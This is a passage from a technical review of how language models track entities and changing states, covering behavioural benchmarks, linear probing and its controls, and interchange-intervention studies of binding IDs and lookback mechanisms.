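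Much of this disagreement comes from the form of the question. Pythia models of every size did no better than chance on explicit questions. In a second family, OLMo 2, instruction tuning raised explicit scores by up to 52.4 points. It did not improve implicit scores, and the smallest model's implicit score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that the tuning helps a model express what it has tracked but doesn't improve the tracking itself. If so, some small models that failed the boxes task, which required them to write out a list, may have been tracking more than their answers showed.

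The two tests also differ in how many facts an answer requires. Drożdż and Heilbron ask where an object is, which requires one fact, while Kim and Schuster ask what a box contains, which requires a fact about every object that might be in it. Suppose a model places each object correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. It will name all three objects in a full box about 73% of the time ($0.9^3$), and its whole answer will be correct less often than that, because it may also list an object that belongs elsewhere.

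Questions about the stories are also easier to answer with a shortcut. Drożdż and Heilbron print 22 examples, and a program that outputs the last location named with the object would get all 22 right. The examples state every move an object makes, and nobody takes an object away or empties one container into another. A template generated the other stories, so the shortcut probably works for them too.

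The wrong continuations are also easy to rule out. Only two of the eleven printed pairs use the object's previous location as the wrong continuation, the mistake a reader who missed an update would make. In three pairs, the wrong location doesn't appear in the story, so a model could avoid it just by favouring words from the story.

Drożdż and Heilbron checked whether models were relying on familiar pairings such as keys and boxes. When they replaced the objects with invented words, and with unlikely things such as a volcano or justice, accuracy changed by less than three percentage points. This rules out guessing from what usually goes where, but it doesn't rule out the last-location rule, which works equally well whatever the object is.

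The results are therefore compatible. A small language model can connect an object with the latest place the text gives for it, at least well enough to prefer the right continuation. Writing out the contents of a box after several changes takes more parameters or more training. Neither study shows that training on code is necessary, because the training data for both Pythia and OLMo 2 included code.

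### Which facts come first in training

Understanding that David doesn't know his wine has moved requires knowing that it has moved. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested whether models learn to track what has happened before they learn to track what a character knows about it. They put the same questions to many copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia, which the models' developers had saved during training and published.

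In one story, David leaves some wine in the garage. While he is out, Marta moves it to the fridge. The model then continues a sentence about where David will look, or about what happened, and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the two possible answers. The largest model, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, learned to identify an object's first and last locations earlier and better than it learned to predict where a character with a false belief would look. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance on the belief questions, perhaps because they had trained on roughly a tenth as much text.

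OLMo 2 also learned who had moved the object to its final location. But when asked who had put it in its first location, the model favoured the wrong person throughout training. In the wine story, this would mean answering Marta to both questions. The model would give the same answers if it named whoever moved the object last, but Rivière and colleagues didn't test whether it did.

The answers about Marta's beliefs were worse. She moved the wine to the fridge herself, so she must know it is there, but after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model tended to prefer the garage. Its preference for the original location was stronger in stories where David's belief was false, as if it had attributed his mistake to her. The model fails the coherence criterion here even though it can identify where the wine is, who took it there and, in some wordings, where David thinks it is.

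### Long texts

These stories are all short, but current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens. Developers often test them by hiding a fact in a long text and asking for it. This tests recall, because the text states the answer, whereas the answer to a tracking question may not appear anywhere in the text.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested recall and tracking separately in 30 models. One tracking task has 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. The model reads a long series of swaps and must say where the balls on one table end up. In another, it must keep count of the coins in each pile as coins are added and removed and the piles change places. A third asks what would happen to a new order in a simulated stock market. A person with enough time could get every answer right. At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two other commercial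 models had nearly perfect recall, but on these three tasks they often did no better than a simple guess, such as naming random cups or repeating how many coins each pile had at the start.

The models did better than guessing on some tracking tasks and at some lengths. Yen and colleagues also used more practical tasks, such as following a file of code through a series of edits. They measured each score in standard deviations above or below the average for all models and lengths. Over all six tracking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 2.07 above average at 8,000 tokens to 1.28 above at 128,000, and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 2.04 above to 0.52 above. The simple guesses scored 0.40 below average at 128,000 tokens.

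Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code and allowed about 16,000 extra tokens for those that reason in writing. One open model, Qwen 3.5, wrote out the cup swaps one by one and ran out of tokens after more than 800. Doubling the allowance to 32,000 tokens didn't generally help the open models. A model that could write and run a short program could easily track the cups, but the program would then store their positions instead of the model.

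*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tests Jev, a model that picks an option in a single pass without written reasoning. Jev found every record in texts of up to 20,000 tokens, but it made mistakes when the answer depended on several updates to the same user's projects. The mistakes began at two updates, and at sixteen its accuracy was between 53% and 80%. Of its 145 wrong answers, 134 gave an earlier state for the right user and three confused one user with another. Jev could find each of the later updates when asked about it, but often left them out when it had to combine them.

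*When Context Changes* (2026) describes a test in which stronger models were given a long history of rearrangements, each dependent on the ones before, and had to name the current occupant of a given slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Opus named a previous occupant in 13 cases and reached its limit of 128,000 tokens without answering in the other nine. When the prompt supplied the current state, both models answered all 40 correctly. Both could therefore interpret the question and use the state, but failed to work out the state from the history.

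Length alone doesn't explain such failures. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which produces four versions of one long series of updates. The versions have the same number of variables and the same update positions, and differ only in how each update sets the new value, as the table shows with the key and the coin.

| Kind of update | Example | Typical share of steps that could affect the final state | Result for commercial models |
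|---|---|---|---|
| The value never changes | The key is in Box 1 throughout | 8% | strong |
| A stated value replaces the old one | Put the key in Box 2 | 8% | strong |
| The new value depends on the old one | Move the key to the next box along | 76% | falls to chance in long texts |
| Values trade places | Swap the key and the coin | 75% | falls to chance in long texts |

The third column explains most of the difference. If every sentence names the box the key goes into, a model needs only the last sentence about the key. If each sentence moves the key to the next box, a model that misses one move will be wrong from then on, unless a second mistake cancels the first. The standard boxes task and the stories about tidying a room both state the destinations, so they belong with the updates that current models handle well.

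The commercial models in this test were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all released in September 2026. They did well when updates stated the new value, but their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens when the new value depended on the current state. Open models with 7 billion parameters were about 90% accurate on stated values and at chance on swaps at every length. Smaller models did much better when the same sequence was written as sentences about "magic numbers", a style common in recall tests, than when it was written as instructions for filling in a spreadsheet.

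Some of these limits may come from the design of transformers. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* proves that an idealised transformer can handle updates like "move to the next box along" in texts of any length. But if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, the transformer can't handle every possible series of swaps. The proof concerns a single pass, so it doesn't apply to a model that writes out its working. It also doesn't explain why real models fail on the "next box along" updates that the idealised transformer can handle.

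Conversations test the same ability less artificially, because people change their plans and correct themselves. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports that the small GPT-5.4 Nano did best among the models given the full transcript, scoring 0.277 out of 1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.149 with the full transcript and 0.363 with a system that kept an explicit record of the current state. The dialogues contain deliberate traps and the models are cheap, so these scores don't show how the best models would do. *MemOps* (2026) likewise reports that models get worse at reconstructing a series of changes as the surrounding conversation grows.

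### What a high score rules out

What a good score shows depends on which shortcuts would fail on the questions. A model that does well on boxes whose contents have changed isn't just repeating the opening description. If it also does well on MoveContents, it isn't just matching each object with the last box named beside it. Success on a long series of swaps would rule out nearly every method that skips sentences, since most of the sentences affect the answer.

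None of this shows that a model updates a record as it reads. In the cup game, only about one swap in a hundred involves the table in the question, so a model could pick out those swaps after reading the question and work through them without ever representing the other 99 tables. Yen and colleagues tried listing the stock-market orders from last to first, and most of the models they compared did almost as well as with the original order. This is weak evidence against the models building up the state of the market one order at a time, because a model that was mostly guessing would also score about the same in either order.

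A model can even work out the result of a series of swaps without computing the states in between. Two consecutive swaps amount to a single rearrangement, so a model could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and apply the result to the opening state. According to Drożdż and Heilbron, other researchers have found parallel methods like this in transformers trained on such problems. Tang and colleagues found that larger models without this special training retrieve the relevant words from across the text in parallel instead of building up the state.

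If a model writes out where everyone is after each line and then reads the answer off its list, its record of the situation is in the text. That may be all a user needs, but a correct answer reached this way is little evidence about whether the model could hold the same state in its activations.

A low score is just as hard to interpret. Kim and Schuster point out that their task requires many abilities besides tracking, and that models may differ mainly in one of those, such as working out a sentence's meaning from its parts. The form of the answer can matter as much. If Drożdż and Heilbron had asked only explicit questions, the largest Pythia model would have seemed unable to keep track of a postcard put into a box.

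## Reading the state from a model's activations

A probe doesn't require a written answer, so it might find the key's location even in a model that can't write out what a box contains.

### How a probing study works

To look for the key's location in a model's activations, a researcher might start with a program that writes 5,000 stories about the key, the coin and the two boxes. The stories differ in their opening and in the number and order of changes. The program tracks every object as it writes, so it can label each story with the key's correct location (Box 1, Box 2 or neither). The researcher runs the model on each story and saves the residual stream at one token and one layer, such as the final full stop at layer 20. If the model's vectors have 4,096 numbers, each story yields a labeled list of 4,096 numbers.

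Next, the researcher trains the probe on 4,000 of the stories. A linear probe gives each location a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector $h$, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{location} \mid h) = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $W$ holds 4,096 weights for each of the three locations, $b$ holds one constant for each, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$, but not the model itself, until the correct locations get high probabilities. With this many weights and only 4,000 stories, the probe could fit the training stories perfectly even if the vectors were random, so only its accuracy on the other 1,000 stories counts. The researcher can then repeat the procedure for the coin, for other layers and for other tokens.

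Suppose the probe gives the key's correct location in 80% of the new stories. That would be impressive if the key were equally likely to be in any of the three places. But if the key were still in its original box in 80% of the stories, the result would show nothing, because always guessing that box would be just as accurate.

### Beakers and text adventures

Li and colleagues ran a study of this kind on BART and T5, two small language models with 139 million and 220 million parameters. They used two sets of texts. In the first, called Alchemy, each text lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid ("the first beaker has 2 green") and continues with human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix the liquids. The second set comes from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games. Each of its texts describes a room and then records what a player does and how the game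 responds. They trained each model further to continue these texts, then froze it and trained the probes.

Their probe has to choose among candidate descriptions of a beaker. To represent a candidate $\phi$, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", they ran that sentence through the same model and averaged its vectors to get $e(\phi)$. To represent what the model has stored about beaker $b$, they averaged the vectors at the words that introduce it in the text, which gives $h_b$. The probe picks the candidate that best matches a linear transformation of $h_b$:

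$$\hat{\phi} = \arg\max_{\phi}\; e(\phi) \cdot (W h_b + c)$$

The activations for the opening description can encode a beaker's final state because these encoders also use the text that comes later. For TextWorld, the probe instead labels each statement about an object or a pair of objects as true, false or unknown.

| Method | Alchemy: beakers correct | TextWorld: objects and pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
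| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 95.2% |
| Probe on T5 without the further training | 74.1% | 94.3% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Repeating the initial state | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Giving the most common final state | 32.4% | 81.8% |

In Alchemy, the probe got all seven beakers right at once only 14.3% of the time for T5 and 7.6% for BART. Information about a beaker's contents was mainly in the words introducing that beaker. A probe given the words introducing a different beaker did barely better than always guessing the most common final state.

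Li and colleagues then tested whether the models use these representations, in a version of Alchemy with computer-written instructions. They took two texts that began the same way but ended by draining different beakers, for example the first beaker in one text and the second in the other. They encoded both texts, then copied the vectors for the second beaker's description from the text that drained it into the encoding of the text that drained the first. The combined encoding should represent both beakers as empty, so the model's next instruction should not use liquid from either. With the combined encoding, 75.4% of T5's instructions met this standard, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original encodings. The corresponding figures for BART were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%.

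### Unchanged and emptied beakers

Kim and Schuster went back to the Alchemy results and sorted the beakers by what had happened to them. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven, so 62.7% of the probed beakers were in their initial state. Another 24.9% had started with liquid and were now empty. An instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" gives that result away whatever the beaker held before. Kim and Schuster counted both kinds as trivial, which makes 87.6% in all. The probe was right about 86.8% of the trivial cases and 3.1% of the others. Weighting the two scores by their share of the data gives back roughly the accuracy that Li and colleagues reported:

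$$0.876 \times 86.8\% + 0.124 \times 3.1\% \approx 76.0\% + 0.4\% \approx 76\%$$

A probe that got every trivial case right and every other case wrong would have scored 87.6%, well above the real one.

An appendix by Li and colleagues gives similar evidence. When the BART probe was wrong about a beaker, it gave the initial contents 36.8% of the time and "empty" the other 63.2%. It never made any other kind of mistake, such as getting the colour right and the amount wrong. A probe would make these errors if it could detect little more than whether an instruction had emptied the beaker.

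The TextWorld results have a similar weakness. Some facts are the same in every game, such as the chest of drawers being in the bedroom, so a probe can memorise them without reading anything from the model. Kim and Schuster found that always choosing the most common answer in the training data is right 88.5% of the time, which makes the probe's 96.9% less impressive. The edits are also less conclusive, because the copied vectors always came from a text that drained the beaker. They show that the word "drain" changes the vectors for the correct beaker's description and that this change affects the model's output. To show that those vectors encode the beaker's full state, the researchers would have to copy vectors from a text whose instruction doesn't reveal the outcome.

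The reanalysis therefore removes the evidence that these models represent the result of pouring one beaker into another, or of several changes in a row. But the probe still did about ten percentage points better on the trained models than on a network with random weights. The trained models connected an instruction with the description of the right beaker, which sometimes appeared several sentences earlier. Some instructions identify a beaker only by its contents ("the last red beaker"), so even finding the beaker to empty may require some tracking of what the beakers contain.

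The models may have kept track of the liquid despite scoring 3.1%, because the test also requires them to add and to know how colours combine. For example, pouring three units of red into a beaker with one unit of green and then mixing makes four units of brown. Kim and Schuster say that the test may be at fault, and their boxes task requires neither skill.

### What each control rules out

The simplest baseline for a probe is to repeat the initial state. A probe that beats it must be using more than the opening description. Another baseline is to always guess the most common answer, which is harder to beat in TextWorld. Beating either baseline doesn't show whether the model or the probe worked out the state.

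To find that out, a researcher can give the same probe the raw text. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, did this with short stories in which people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. Liu's decoder, a much more elaborate probe, estimates after each sentence where every person is and who holds each object. It carries its earlier estimates forward unless the vector for the current sentence signals a change. It then applies a fixed rule to find each object's location $O_t$ after sentence $t$:

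$$O_t = \begin{cases} \text{the holder's location} & \text{if someone holds the object} \\ O_{t-1} & \text{if nobody does} \end{cases}$$

The decoder found 98.1% of object locations using the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It found 98.5% when Liu gave it only the vectors for the current sentence's words from before the model's layers process them. The decoder was tracking the objects itself and didn't need the model's layers to do so. A plain linear probe on the model's activations found 42.0% of locations and got no story entirely right.

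Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest comparing the model with a network that has random weights. This comparison shows whether training has made the state easier to read.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They studied probes that read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

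| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds only a tenth of a point of accuracy but greatly increases the probe's capacity to memorise, which is one reason researchers prefer linear probes. Accuracy alone can also mislead when comparing networks. A linear probe on an untrained network reached 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as on ELMo, but its selectivity was 20.6.

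*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* criticises control tasks because their random labels create an artificial task best solved by pure memorisation, which may reveal little about how the probe handles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell sharply when the probe read an untrained network instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends partly on the activations, not only on the probe.

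Attaching labels to words makes little sense when the situation changes, so researchers have adapted the idea. *Refit the Probe* (2026) keeps each sequence of states intact but attaches it to the wrong input. Probes trained on these labels did no better than a guess based on position, while probes trained on the correct labels scored between 94% and 100% on small models trained to track states. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. In the box stories, this would detect a probe that had learned only that the key is usually in Box 2 by the fifth sentence.

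High selectivity is not enough to show that a model represents a situation, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a sign that the activations really encode the property in question. Li and colleagues tested whether a probe could read one beaker's contents from the description of another. The probe easily beat a control task with random labels but failed on the non-trivial cases. Most beakers' contents stay the same, so a probe can score well by predicting no change, and a comparison with random labels can't reveal that shortcut.

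Testing a probe on new entities and wordings rules out a different kind of memorising. Li and colleagues tested on new games, but the rooms had the same layout as in training and the chest of drawers was still in the bedroom, so a probe could have memorised these details. Similarly, a probe trained on "Put the coin in Box 1" may have learned to recognise that phrase. If so, it should do badly on "The coin now goes into the first container".

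The most informative control for entity tracking is to report the non-trivial cases separately, as Kim and Schuster did. Which cases are trivial depends on the test. Tang and colleagues probe for 100 objects, and a box holds at most three of them, so a probe that marked every object as absent would almost always be right. They therefore give a separate score for the objects that the text mentions.

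### Two characters at one token

A probe can pass all these checks and still find information that the model doesn't use. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found an example in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They gave it 10,000 lists of eight characters, with four sentences about each character that implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They saved the activations at every full stop and trained a probe to identify the traits of all the characters so far from the activations at a single full stop. At the end of a sentence about Mark, for example, the probe had to identify Mark's trait and also that of George, who came before him.

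A single linear classifier would do this badly if the model stored the two traits in different ways. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore trained $K$ classifiers together, along with a router that decides how much each should count for character $e$ at token $t$:

$$p_{e,t} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^{\top} h_t\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation, $W_k$ holds the weights of classifier $k$, and the router supplies the weights $\alpha$. Accuracy was 29.7% with one classifier, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing.

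The probe's accuracy varied widely between characters. It was almost perfect on the character being described and did well on the one before, but did much worse on earlier characters, except for the first in the list. One classifier had specialised in the current character and another in the previous one, and their weights were nearly uncorrelated (0.11). Bogdan and Lindsey call what these two classifiers read the "current-entity slot" and the "prior-entity slot". The same pattern appeared when they trained a separate linear probe for every token and character, so the router didn't create it.

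They then tested how the model uses the prior-entity slot, with shorter lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They ran the model on two versions of a list, copied the activations at one character's words from one version to the other, and checked whether the answer changed. For the question "Who came after Alice?", copying the activations at Bob's words changed the answer. The model apparently finds the words marked as coming after Alice and retrieves the name there. The prior-entity slot also helped the model detect that two neighbours had opposite traits. When the researchers altered the slot at Bob's trait to indicate an "uncool" predecessor, the model became more likely to report a conflict.

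Direct questions gave a different result. The researchers used a version of the list in which Alice wasn't tall and asked the model whether anyone on it was. Copying in the activations at Alice's words from a version where she was tall moved the model towards "yes". Copying the activations at Bob's words had almost no effect, even though they carry information about Alice's trait. The model also relied on the activations at Alice's words, rather than those at Bob's, when it had to name the tall character.

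These experiments don't show whether the model could use the copy if the trait were missing from Alice's own words, because nobody erased it there. They do show that a probe can read the answer to a question from a place that the model doesn't ordinarily use to answer it.

Bogdan and Lindsey also wrote sentences that are hard to understand without linking two people to one word: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Models had to complete a sentence about what one of them prepares or consumes, without writing out their reasoning. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance, and much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, often answered wrongly. Even a score of 75% wouldn't show that a model had stored both links, because a model that stored only one link for each object would answer half the questions correctly and could guess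 half of the rest.

Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name can carry its own link. The difficulty therefore seems to come from having to attach two links to one word. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the newest models tested, handled the original sentences well. They may store both links at the same word or spread them over neighbouring words, but Bogdan and Lindsey couldn't tell which because they tested these models only by their answers.

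### Available but unused

A model's activations can also contain the correct information when its answer is wrong. The 2026 paper *Attention Deficits in Language Models* tested a model on questions with about 50 possible answers, then trained a linear probe on the final layer using only the questions the model had answered wrongly. The probe found the correct value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. A question-answering test would count these cases as failures to track the value, even though the probe could read it. If the same holds for stories, a model may make some errors because it fails to use the state it represents.

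Even when a probe's direction affects the output, parts of that direction may have no effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked these by how closely each matched the probe's direction, then by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Over five repeated runs, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 10.5% against 5.9%, but the shared features had the larger effect each time.

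### When a probe fails

A probe may fail because it tests for the right information in the wrong form. If Bogdan and Lindsey had used a single classifier, they would have seen 29.7% accuracy and might have concluded that the model kept little information about earlier characters. The score of Li and colleagues' BART probe fell from 75.0% to 45.7% when they described the candidate states with a list of amounts and colours instead of sentences, even though the model's activations for the story were the same.

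A more powerful probe may recover a state that a linear probe misses. The linear probe recovered the complete state of all seven beakers from BART's activations 7.55% of the time. Li and colleagues then trained a whole BART decoder to write out the state from the same activations, and it was correct 53.5% of the time. The activations may contain much more about the beakers than the linear probe found. But a BART decoder is itself a language model and could have tracked the pouring and mixing on its own, as Liu's decoder tracked the people and objects. The same method scored 0% on a network with random weights, so training matters, but perhaps only because it makes the words and their order easier to recover. Giving the decoder the unprocessed word vectors would be a better test.

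A probe can also do badly at a token that strongly affects the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count shapes. In the middle layers, a probe on the part of the image containing a shape predicted the total poorly. Yet copying those activations from an image with two shapes into the model's run on an image with one shape changed its answer from one to two. In the last layers, the probe was over 90% accurate, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer.

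For these reasons, a probe's failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a state. It is stronger evidence if the same kind of probe succeeds on a related question using the same activations. For example, Tang and colleagues' linear probes could identify what was in the box being asked about but did poorly at identifying where every object was. A general inability to read that token's activations therefore can't explain the failure.

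## Changing activations to test what the model uses

Li and colleagues copied activations from one beaker text into another, and Bogdan and Lindsey did the same with lists of characters. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. It is most informative when they first use a specific algorithm to predict what the model will answer after the swap.

### Swapping one activation between two texts

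Suppose a model reads "The key is in Box 1 and the coin is in Box 2. The key is in Box" and continues with "1". A researcher suspects that the model determines whether the key's clause comes first or second, then retrieves the box number from that clause. To test this, the researcher writes another text with the clauses in the opposite order and different box numbers: "The coin is in Box 3 and the key is in Box 4. The key is in Box". The model continues with "4".

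The researcher runs the model on the new text and saves the activation at the final token in one layer, such as layer 20. They then run the model on the original text, replace the activation at the same token and layer with the saved one, and let the later layers finish. Those layers can still attend to the original text, so any change in the answer comes from the copied activation.

| Content of the copied activation | Predicted answer |
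|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | Box 1 |
| The word "key", for later layers to look up | Box 1 |
| The position "second" | Box 2 |
| The finished answer | Box 4 |

The suspected algorithm predicts Box 2. The researcher repeats the swap on many pairs of texts and counts how often the model gives the answer that the algorithm gives after the matching swap. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy:

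$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{model}(o_i;\, h \leftarrow h(c_i)) = \text{algorithm}(o_i;\, v \leftarrow v(c_i))\big]$$

Here $o_i$ is the original text and $c_i$ is the text that supplies the replacement. $h$ is the activation, and $v$ is the step of the algorithm that $h$ supposedly carries out. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

After the last layer, the final token's vector already determines the next word, so copying it always produces "4" and doesn't show how the model computed the answer. Researchers therefore repeat the swap at every layer and look for the range of layers in which each predicted answer appears.

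### Tags that link an entity to its attribute

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used swaps to study binding. One of their texts says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model attaches one tag, called a binding ID, to both "Alice" and "France" and a different one to both "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer, it finds the country whose tag matches Bob's. They also proposed that the model simply adds the tag to the vector for the word. For the name $e$ and the country $a$ in pair $k$, the activations would then be

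$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \quad\text{and}\quad f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where the $f$ terms represent the words and the $b$ terms the tags.

They tested several predictions of this hypothesis on LLaMA-30B, an open model from 2023. When they replaced the activation at "France" with the one at the first country in another text, the model associated Alice with the new country and Bob with the same country as before, as predicted. They also changed the numbers that encode word position so that the two names in effect traded places. The hypothesis predicted that this would make no difference, and it made almost none.

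The most direct test used an estimate of the difference between the two tags, averaged over 500 texts. Adding this difference to one country's activation and subtracting it from the other's should swap the tags without changing the words. The table shows how often the model's answers still matched the original text.

| Tags exchanged on | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
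|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| The countries | 0% | 3% |
| The names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Any of these, using random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

The result for both exchanges together is the most convincing. The second exchange undid the effect of the first, as it should if the model compares tags. If each exchange had merely damaged the activations, two should have done at least as much harm as one.

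The tags also partly carry over between tasks. In texts with three pairs, the model answered 88% of questions correctly with tags estimated from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruits, 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes and 47% with tags from biographies. Guessing would give 33%. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tried from two families, but they also found that a model solved one question-answering task in another way. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a stricter version of the test that estimates the tags from half of the entities and applies them to the other half, so the tags can't depend on particular names.

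Binding IDs also help explain why a probe can fail at an important token. In "the key is in Box 1", the activation at "key" can't contain the box number, because the number comes later in the sentence. But *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that an early token can hold an address that the model later associates with the value. A probe for the box number would find nothing at "key", even if the model needed the address there to answer.

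*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) credits Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) with showing that the tags, called ordering IDs, record the order in which entities appear and occupy a small part of each activation. In 2024, an earlier team led by Prakash traced entity tracking to a small circuit of attention heads, which use an entity's position to retrieve its attribute. Ordering IDs fit with the finding that exchanging word positions had little effect, because a model could work out the order as it reads and then rely on the stored tag.

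### The lookback mechanism

Prakash and colleagues used ordering IDs to explain how a model answers a question from start to finish. They call the basic operation a lookback, and it works much like a cloakroom. The attendant tears a numbered ticket in two, pins one half to the coat and gives the other to its owner. In the model, the address is the copy of an ordering ID stored at an earlier word, next to the information that the model may need later, which is the payload. The pointer is another copy of the same ID, stored at a later token. An attention head at the later token $t$ compares its pointer with the address at each earlier token $s$. The attention that $s$ receives is proportional to

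$$\exp\left(\frac{(W_Q r_t)\cdot(W_K r_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $r_t$ and $r_s$ are the residual streams at the two tokens, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared. If the pointer and address match, this number is large and the head brings the payload forward.

They tested this on CausalToM, a set of simple stories. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must output what one character believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that character hasn't seen it filled.

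According to their hypothesis, the model needs two lookbacks to answer a question about what Carla believes is in the cup. As it processes the text, it stores the IDs "second character" and "second object" at the word "coffee", along with the ID "second drink". In the binding lookback, the question creates pointers to the second character and second object, which match the address at "coffee" and retrieve "second drink". The answer lookback then uses that ID as its pointer to retrieve the word "coffee".

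To test the answer lookback, they wrote a counterfactual story with the same question, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob comes second and fills the bottle with another new drink. They copied the activation at the final token from the run on this story into the run on the original. If the activation contained the finished answer, the model should output "tea". If it contained only the ID "first drink", the model should retrieve the first drink in the original story and output "beer".

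In Llama-3-70B, the answer changed to tea in all 80 pairs of stories when the copied activation came from a layer after 56, and it consistently changed to beer when the activation came from layers 34 to 52.

Beer isn't the correct answer to either story, and the word doesn't appear in the counterfactual. If the swap had carried over the finished answer, the model would have said tea. If it had carried over nothing useful, or only that the question was about Carla and the cup, the model would have said coffee. The hypothesis ruled out both answers in advance, so it could easily have failed.

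An experiment with the ordering IDs of the characters and objects makes it less plausible that the swap simply suppressed "coffee", which might leave beer as the likeliest answer because the original story contains only two drinks. Prakash and colleagues exchanged these IDs at the words where they first appear. If the model recalculates everything afterwards, the pointer and the address both change and still match, so the answer should stay the same. If the researchers hold the activations at the drink words fixed, only the pointer changes, and the model should retrieve the wrong drink. Both predictions were correct. They also found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B using stories with three drinks, where suppressing one would still leave two possible answers.

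| Layers in Llama-3-70B | Where | What the swaps found there |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | characters and objects | their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | drinks | the address (character and object IDs) and the payload (drink ID) |
| 34–52 | final token | the ID of the drink that answers the question |
| 52–56 | final token | the model retrieves the drink |
| after 56 | final token | the drink itself |

The drink words come before the question, and information flows only from left to right, so the model must have stored the links at the drink words without any information about the question. This is a record of the situation in a limited sense. It resembles Heim's file cards, except that each card is stored at a different word and the model retrieves one only when a question requires it.

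Some of the stories add a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions, which means he knows what is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues found evidence of a third lookback in these stories. Changing the activations of the added sentence affected the answer only up to layer 23, and changing those of the question and answer tokens affected it only after layer 31. Between these layers, the answer was affected only when both were changed, as one would expect if a pointer and an address have to match. They suspect that this lookback retrieves the ordering ID of the character being observed, but they can't tell from stories with only two characters.

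In BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, the answer pointer and the answer appeared at similar layers to those in the less varied stories, but in quite different subspaces (sets of directions in the activations). Llama-3-70B therefore seems to use the same procedure for both sets but store the information in different formats. By Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion, this counts against a single record that one method could read across texts.

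### Position, names and direct pointers

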